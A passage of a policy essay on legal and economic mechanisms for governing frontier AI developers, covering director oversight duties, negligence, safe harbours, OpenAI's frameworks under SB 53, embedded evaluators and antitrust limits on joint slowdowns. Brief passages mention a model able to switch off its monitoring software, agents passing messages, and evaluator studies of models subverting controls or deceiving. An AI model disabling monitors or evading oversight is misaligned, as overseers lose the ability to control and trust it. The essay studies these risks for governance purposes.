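Regulation also affects claims that directors failed to pay attention. Clovis, the drug developer whose shareholders' lawsuit got past the first hearing in 2019, had no products on the market and was relying on a lung cancer drug. Its trial rules counted a tumour response only if a later scan confirmed it. Clovis told investors that about 60% of patients had responded, but that figure included unconfirmed responses, and the confirmed rate was roughly half as high. When the company disclosed this in November 2015, its shares lost about 70% of their value in a day.

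According to the complaint, the directors had seen reports that revealed the problem. The court let the claim proceed, reasoning that a board's oversight of mission-critical operations must be "more rigorously exercised" (quoted by the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics). The directors could tell from the rules for clinical trials which numbers mattered and how to count them.

SolarWinds was not subject to comparable rules. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to its network software, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update. Shareholders sued, alleging that two board committees responsible for cybersecurity had not reported on it to the full board before the attack. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that this might be poor oversight but dismissed the claim. The shareholders had not alleged that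 the company knowingly broke any law. They pointed to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange, but that guidance did not require particular security procedures.

The Clovis and SolarWinds cases are not perfectly comparable, because Clovis's directors had allegedly seen the bad news and SolarWinds' directors had not. The Center thinks a risk might count as mission critical without a matching law if the company depends heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread, and voluntary standards point to a duty to act. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. But SolarWinds' shareholders lost their case, and they could have made much the same argument about cybersecurity.

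### What a testing law would change for a board

If a statute had required the test and the lawyers had told the directors so, the hospital board's vote would have been a knowing violation. The business judgment rule would not have protected the directors, and their careful minutes would have helped prove that they knew of the requirement.

A law would also change how a court reads reports to the board. The second of the three AI boards described earlier heard three times that a model could switch off its monitoring software. If a statute required working monitors, each report would describe a breach of the law, whereas much of the bad news at Boeing described only a business risk. A letter from the regulator would give shareholders a good reason to demand the company's records.

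Vague laws give leaders' duties less content. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity. If lawyers sincerely advise directors that their company's security is adequate, the directors are not knowingly breaking the law, even if a regulator later disagrees. An exact rule such as "run monitoring on every evaluation of a dangerous ability" would be far more useful to a shareholder.

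### When a breach proves carelessness

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect this kind of person from this kind of accident. An injured patient therefore does not have to show that anyone broke the rule knowingly. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving his buggy at night without the lights the law required when a car hit it and killed him. New York's highest court held that the jury could not excuse the missing lights by deciding that he had been careful enough without them.

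If a statute required the medication test, the patients would no longer need to argue about its cost or the probability of a fault. They would still have to prove that the test would have prevented their injuries. In California, a breach creates only a presumption of negligence, which the developer can rebut by showing that it acted as a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence.

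A claim based on a breach of statute can fail if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In the English case of *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. The sheep's owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on the ship. California's SB 53 addresses only catastrophic risks, so a developer that broke it and injured twelve patients would argue that the law was not meant to prevent those injuries.

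Legislators can also prevent people from claiming damages for a breach of a rule alone. Since 2013, British workers have generally had to prove negligence when an employer breaches health and safety regulations, because Parliament removed most of their right to sue for the breach itself. By contrast, the EU's new product liability rules require courts to presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered.

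### Does compliance protect the developer?

Obeying a statute usually helps a defendant but does not settle the case, because a reasonable company may need to do more than the legal minimum. Federal approval sometimes gives much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The US Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not challenge its design under state law, because the federal drug regulator had examined and approved that particular device before it went on sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost an arm to an anti-nausea drug keep her damages. The same regulator had approved the drug's label, but the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission.

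The difference arose largely because Congress had expressly limited state requirements for medical devices but not for drugs. An AI law that required approval before release would raise the same question, and legislators would do well to answer it in the text.

Legislatures could also create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows a specified standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence to negligence claims if its security programme follows a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST. Connecticut's law is narrower and protects such a company only from punitive damages. As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a defence to many injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their models.

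Supporters of a safe harbour argue that a developer will spend more on precautions if it knows they will count in court. This is a fair point, because after an accident a jury can always think of another test the developer could have run. Opponents reply that a developer with a safe harbour has no legal reason to look for dangers that the standard leaves out. The tugs without radios complied with their industry's customs, so a safe harbour based on those customs would have defeated the cargo owners' claim.

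How much protection from liability a developer gets should depend on who wrote the standard and who checked compliance. A full defence is arguably justified if a regulator has examined a model as closely as the FDA examined the catheter in *Riegel*. The case for one is very weak under a law like SB 53, because the developer itself writes the safety plan that the defence would rest on. Protecting developers only from punitive damages, as in Connecticut, would reward good practice and still let injured patients receive compensation.

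### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which soon led to a dispute over what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not added the required safeguards against the model misbehaving (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

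OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also act on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The critics' reading fits the text better. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the framework's description of the risk, while the list of required safeguards has no such condition, though it applies to large-scale use inside the company. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a director could have sincerely accepted OpenAI's reading, and a sincere mistake is not a knowing violation. Nolan adds that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

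In May, OpenAI published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the one that counts under SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
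| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, chemical to nuclear weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
| Models covered | Models for release, and major new agents used only internally | Mostly released models; internal ones in some cases, for the risk of evading oversight |
| At the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit halt to development |
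| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a release warrants this and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |

Not For Private Gain argues that these differences cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the promises it left out. The most telling difference concerns cyberattacks. Both documents describe the highest level of danger in almost identical words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised in the older document to halt development if a model reached that level, but removed the promise from the enforceable one.

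The newer document is stricter in some respects. It covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters, largely because SB 53 and the EU's Code do. OpenAI must assess the document every year and publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days. The older framework was also less firm than its defenders now suggest. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate can reject its advice. Under certain conditions, OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

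When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document addresses specific legal obligations. This is a normal way for a company's lawyers to organise its promises, and it does not prove that OpenAI wanted to escape the older ones. But, as the critics say, it leaves OpenAI's most demanding commitments in the document that SB 53 does not enforce.

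The missing promise became important within three months. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused many tasks involving Astra but let others continue once they met new requirements for isolation and monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI accepted the pauses and the extra computing, which suggests that the voluntary framework still influenced its decisions.

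Whether it amounted to the promised halt is debatable. OpenAI could argue that listing the new requirements specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising standards it should have written beforehand. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and four weeks later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for OpenAI's new training practices as still in progress. If the Preparedness Framework had been OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53, California could have asked a court to decide. Because it was not, the state would probably have to argue that OpenAI had misled the public about following it.

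### Employees who report problems

Shareholders, patients and regulators can use a rule only if they learn that someone has broken it. They will not always learn this from incident reports. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not meet California's reporting threshold. Employees may know more, but they risk their jobs by speaking up.

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates. Every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

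SB 53 requires a route for safety researchers' warnings to reach the board, which could greatly strengthen the duty of oversight. Boeing's directors benefited from vague reports about the regulator's notices, but directors who ignore a warning sent through this route will find it hard to say later that they did not know.

An engineer outside the safety staff who notices agents passing messages must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation. If no law requires the developer to contain its agents, the engineer may have little protection for reporting a serious danger. EU law covers more people. Since August 2026, it has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act.

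### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices. Anthropic started with six people from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

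OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

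| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see, for a team of six | Its risk assessments, and whether redactions affected its findings | Confidential details, but Anthropic cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, for six people over four months | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work | Confidential details; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
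| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, during six weeks on site | Its own assessment of those tests | The same as for Apollo |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the first results from Anthropic, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

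This worry is legitimate and hard to avoid, because evidence of what speeds up AI research helps rivals as well as anyone assessing the danger. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, particularly since METR says much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

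Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access to OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports other researchers' concern that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. The public knows about this partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

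An evaluator's report could have legal effects that the evaluator does not control. If Apollo reported that an OpenAI model was evading its monitors, OpenAI's directors would find the warning hard to dismiss, and people the model later harmed could use the report to show that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. This gives a company reason to act on bad findings, but also to keep the agreed scope of the evaluation narrow.

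Legislators could reduce the second incentive by making access compulsory. OpenAI can decline to renew Apollo's pilot when it ends in the spring, but it would risk a fine if it refused access for an evaluation that the European Commission ordered under the AI Act.

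## Which mechanism works under which conditions

The European Commission can fine a developer that denies evaluators access, but a regulator with such powers is expensive, and some risks do not justify the cost. Economists compared regulation with lawsuits long before anyone proposed either for frontier AI.

### Liability or regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

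Developers usually know more about their models' risks than regulators do, which favours liability. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use everything it knows about its model, including facts no inspector would think to ask about. A regulator that knows less has to set the same requirement for companies whose risks differ. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that the best uniform requirement suits a company of average risk, so it makes safer companies spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

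Regulators sometimes understand a danger that companies underestimate, and a binding requirement can then correct the companies' mistake. An AI regulator that received incident reports from every developer could be in this position, because each developer knows mainly about its own incidents.

Liability works less well if the company cannot pay for all the harm (the judgment-proof problem) or if the victims may not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. Shavell puts both problems into one formula. A company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

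x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident when the company spends x on care, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, y is the most the company can pay, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The socially best level of spending minimises x + p(x) × h. This total equals the company's only if victims always sue and the company can always pay for the full harm. Otherwise the company takes too little care.

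Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) points out that courts consider a company's care only after it has harmed someone, while a regulator also has to check companies that never harm anyone. If one product in a hundred causes an accident, a regulator may have to examine all hundred, while the courts examine only the one. This saving matters less for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and a single disaster could cost far more than decades of inspections.

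Shavell concluded in 1984 that legal systems are broadly right to leave typical accidents to lawsuits and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. AI creates both kinds of risk. Someone who loses money because a chatbot gave bad tax advice knows which company to sue, and that company can pay. If a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the victims might never learn which model it was, and no developer could compensate them all.

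*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tort law suits many harms from the use of AI reasonably well but should not be the main control on how companies develop frontier models, because judges and juries would then define the standard of care. This objection is strong for dangers that experts barely understand but much weaker for the medication model, because the developer's own staff had described the missing test.

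Unpredictable courts can also discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, it can be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce or even remove liability for companies that meet them. This is the economic case for a safe harbour, and it depends on the regulator making fewer mistakes than the courts.

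### Exact rules or open standards

A legislature that decides to regulate still has to choose how much to settle in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that a rule gets its content before people act, while an open standard such as "reasonable care" gets much of its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did. A rule costs more to write because officials have to study the problem first, but a standard costs more to use because each company needs advice on what it means and each court has to work out the answer again. A rule is therefore better value when similar situations arise often. Companies are also more likely to obey a requirement if they can find out cheaply what it is.

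Suppose officials would need $5 million to write a good rule on monitoring AI agents during tests, and a developer spends $50,000 on advice each time it has to decide what "reasonable monitoring" means. The rule pays for itself after 100 evaluations, which the industry could easily reach. But if new models made the rule obsolete after 40 evaluations, the open standard would have been cheaper. The standard would also be cheaper for a situation that may arise only once, such as a model showing an unforeseen dangerous ability.

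Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. The AI Act's computing threshold is a simple rule, and the 71 objectives for flight software form a complicated one. Critics who call the threshold crude are therefore objecting to its simplicity. Legislators could answer them by making the rule more detailed, without replacing it with an open standard.

### Whose loss, and whose rivals

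Neither Shavell nor Kaplow was writing mainly about company directors, whose duties depend on two further conditions.

A director's duty to a company works best when the company itself bears the loss. If thieves copy an unreleased model, the developer loses something it may have spent billions of dollars to create, so directors who care only about shareholders have a strong reason to pay for security. If the thieves then use the model to attack hospitals, patients bear most of that loss. The same directors need to consider it only to the extent that the company would lose money, customers or its reputation.

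It also matters whether competitors have to take the same precaution, because a board can order an extra test only at its own company.

### A $60 million test

A hypothetical developer is about to release an AI agent that maintains software in hospitals. There is a 1% chance that a fault will spread between hospitals and do $20 billion of harm to patients. A $60 million test would reduce this chance to 0.4%, and the expected harm from $200 million to $80 million. Under Hand's formula, a reasonable developer would run the test because it would prevent $120 million of expected harm, twice what it costs.

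This developer, however, can pay at most $5 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50 million if it skips the test (1% of $5 billion) and $20 million if it runs it (0.4% of $5 billion), so the test saves it $30 million. Under negligence law, running the test would remove its liability altogether, which saves it up to $50 million. Both savings are less than the test's $60 million cost, so the developer skips it.

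Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why a company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes may take proper care under negligence when it would not under strict liability. Proper care lets the company escape liability entirely under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability.

The $50 million is a maximum, because some patients might not sue and others might lose. To win, a patient would generally have to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the accident. Patients could probably show this here, because the test would prevent 60% of such accidents. If it prevented only 40%, it would still be worth running, because it would prevent $80 million in expected harm. But most patients would then lose unless they had evidence about the particular fault, so negligence law would give the developer very little reason to run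 the test.

Directors who put the company's value first would compare the test's $60 million cost with a saving of at most $50 million. They may skip the test without breaching their duty to the shareholders, as long as they inform themselves, act in good faith and break no statute. Patients could still sue the company for negligence, but the board has already counted that expense. Better reports would not change the directors' decision, because three-quarters of the possible loss would fall on people outside the company. The duty leaves the choice to the directors, since the business judgment rule would equally protect a board that ran the test.

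Under a mission-only clause, the directors could not ignore the $15 billion of harm that the company would never pay for. They would have to weigh the $120 million saving against any setback to the mission from running the test, and they would normally run it. A director might still sincerely argue that spending the $60 million on security would prevent more harm.

Now suppose a statute requires the test and sets a fine of $1 million for skipping it, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. Under negligence, the developer's expected cost of skipping the test rises to $51 million, which is still less than the cost of running it. But the statute could influence the directors, because skipping the test would now mean knowingly breaking the law.

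If the regulator can instead stop the product for 30 days, and each day costs the developer $10 million, the sanction is $300 million. Even if nobody could sue, a developer would run the test if it thought the chance of such an order was above one in five. With negligence law in force, a chance above one in thirty would be enough, because the expected loss from the order would only have to make up the remaining $10 million. Lawsuits can therefore reduce how much a regulator needs to inspect.

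A duty on named managers does not depend on what the company can pay either. Under negligence law, the company saves at least $10 million by skipping the test, but few executives would risk prison for that saving if they thought prosecution was likely.

### Changing the numbers

If the developer could pay $6 billion, the test would save it $60 million under negligence, just enough to cover the test's cost. Under strict liability, the developer would have to be able to pay $10 billion for the test to save that much. The table shows the results for other figures. Unless a row gives a different number, the test costs $60 million, the developer can pay $5 billion, and every victim entitled to damages sues and wins.

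| Change to the example | Saving from the test under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the developer run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay only $500 million | $3 million | $5 million | No |
| The developer can pay $8 billion | $48 million | $80 million | Only under negligence |
| The developer can pay $20 billion | $120 million | $200 million | Yes |
| It can pay $20 billion, but the chance of a lawsuit is 40% | $48 million | $80 million | Only under negligence |
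| It can pay $20 billion, but the chance of a lawsuit is 20% | $24 million | $40 million | No |
| The test costs $25 million | $30 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The test costs $150 million, and the developer can pay $20 billion | $120 million | Nothing, because reasonable care does not require the test | No, and it is right not to |

Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and could pay for an accident of this size, so the prospect of lawsuits might be enough to make it run the test. A small start-up selling the same agent couldn't pay, so a regulator would need to require the test. A regulator would also need to require it of Anthropic if the accident could cost trillions of dollars, because Anthropic couldn't pay for that either.

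A rule requiring the $150 million test would make the developer spend that much to prevent only $120 million of expected harm. Officials who do not know what a test costs or how well it works could easily make this mistake, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would have good reason to avoid it.

Compulsory insurance could help a developer that cannot pay. Excluding the insurer's own costs, a policy covering the full $20 billion would cost $200 million without the test and $80 million with it, so testing would save the developer $120 million in premiums. But it would save this only if the insurer checks that the test took place and lowers the premium.

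The developer would probably not buy this policy voluntarily, because three-quarters of the premium would pay for harm it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell makes the same point about someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage. A tax equal to the expected harm would have much the same effect as the premium, and a company with $5 billion could afford it, but officials would then have to estimate each model's risk themselves.

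*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that strict (no-fault) liability generally complements regulation by insurers, and that insurers' ability to reduce a kind of harm is a reason to make AI developers more liable for it. Shavell's model suggests that strict liability helps because a careful company owes nothing under negligence, so it has little need for insurance and no insurer to inspect it. A legislature that relies on insurers therefore has a reason to choose strict liability, but has a reason to choose negligence if it relies on developers having their own money at stake.

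In Shavell's 1983 model, using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower requirement than it would without liability, because the prospect of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum. This advantage disappears when companies can pay for so little of the harm, or victims sue so rarely, that no company does more than the rule requires. The regulator then has to set the requirement as if there were no lawsuits. That is probably the realistic assumption for the worst AI disasters.

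### Several companies behind one accident

One company may train the hospital agent's model, another add a memory system, a third sell the finished product, and a nurse approve what the agent does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's economic analysis of accidents to such chains. It argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that if several parties could each reduce it, none should escape liability entirely. At present, it argues, the person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of a faulty memory system is not.

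Making an AI developer liable does not guarantee a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other firms access to its AI, and finds that the provider's liability gives the companies a direct reason to invest in safety but also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves them less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one version of the model, the provider raises its fees to cover the liability, and no company's profits or safety spending change.

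That last result should worry legislators who expect liability alone to change how developers behave, but it holds only if the developer can pass the whole cost on to its customers. A hospital software firm that could switch to a cheaper model might refuse to pay, and the developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk.

### When rivals are racing

Much of the cost of a safety test comes from competition. Suppose that $45 million of the $60 million is sales lost to a rival that launches first, and the test itself costs the other $15 million. If every developer has to run the test, no rival can launch first by skipping it, so most of those sales are only delayed. The test might then cost each developer little more than $15 million, which is less than the $30 million it saves under strict liability. A board that had lawfully skipped the test when its rivals didn't have to run it could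 now run it for the shareholders' benefit.

Liability law applies to every developer too, but it has less effect on one with little to lose. The start-up with $500 million in the table saves only $3 million or $5 million by testing, so it can launch early while a richer rival pays for precautions. A rule removes this advantage, but a $60 million test would burden the start-up much more than its rival.

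*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which the winner takes most of the reward but everyone suffers if there is a disaster. Suppose being first is worth $10 billion, being second $1 billion, and the race exposes each company to an expected loss of $12 billion whoever wins. The winner expects to lose $2 billion and the runner-up $11 billion, so each company tries to win, although both would do better if neither raced. The $12 billion does not affect the decision because it is the same whether a company wins or loses. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which companies rush ahead despite expecting to lose money.

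This is a serious problem for the hope that leaders will be careful because a disaster would hurt them too. But the model assumes that one company cannot reduce the danger much by stopping. A developer far ahead of its rivals could reduce the risk by slowing down and still be ahead.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among many firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance, and find that the firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms' capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Inspectors with access to both firms would therefore be useful even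 if they never imposed fines.

These models describe how firms would act if they calculated carefully, but real companies sometimes act differently. OpenAI's costly training pause in August 2026 may be an example, although pressure after the Hugging Face attack could also explain it.

### The dispute over a joint slowdown

Developers could also try to bind one another by agreement. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

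The subscribers, who want to represent paying customers nationwide, say that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They argue that rivals may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

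The suit's obvious weakness is that the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought the companies had not yet had those conversations.

But if the companies did agree on a slower pace, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. An agreement to share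 a testing method would be much easier to defend than one to release fewer models.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly supports this view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thinks existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan, though customers can still sue whatever the department answers.

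Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, Huamani reports. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

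A narrower option is to exempt the sharing of information about threats, as a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would do (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). This would help developers defend themselves but would not cover a joint slowdown. Regulators could also give clearer guidance on what existing law allows, an option that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered in November. The Justice Department and the FTC are already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

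Critics are right to be wary of a broad antitrust exemption. It would allow developers to slow down together without requiring any of them to do so, and they could use the same meetings to protect their profits. A public rule avoids most of this problem because companies can obey it without agreeing with one another, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for it together. Its main limitation is that a US rule cannot bind a Chinese developer that stays out of the American market.

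The table below compares the mechanisms on Shavell's four conditions and the two that matter for leaders' duties.

| Mechanism | Who has to understand the risk? | Does it work if the company cannot pay for the harm? | Who has to act? | What does it cost to run? | Does it work when outsiders bear the loss? | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties of care and oversight | The board | Poorly, because directors need count only the company's loss | The company or a shareholder | Little until a lawsuit | Only as far as the company also suffers | Not to the same precaution |
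| Mission-only clause | The board | Yes, if directors follow it | An attorney general | Little, but checking motives is hard | Yes, if directors follow it | No |
| Safety duty on named managers | The managers, then a court | Yes, because the penalty is personal | A regulator or prosecutor | Moderate | Yes, for the harms the law covers | Yes, but they may choose different precautions |
| Negligence | The developer, then a court | Up to a point, and better than strict liability | The injured person | Little until an accident, then a lot | Yes, if the victims can prove their case | Yes, but weakly if they have little to lose |
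| Strict liability | Mainly the developer | Less well than negligence | The injured person | Little until an accident | Yes, if the victims can trace the harm | Yes, but weakly if they have little to lose |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | The insurer, then the injured person | Moderate | Yes, if the insurer checks precautions | Yes |
| Exact rule with a stop order | The regulator, in advance | Yes | The regulator | High, but low per case if the rule applies often | Yes | Yes, within the regulator's reach |
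| Open standard with a stop order | The developer and the regulator | Yes | The regulator | High for each case | Yes | Yes, though its meaning may vary |
| Agreement between developers | The developers | Yes, if they keep to it | The other developers | Low, apart from the antitrust risk | Only if the developers choose to protect outsiders | Only those that join |
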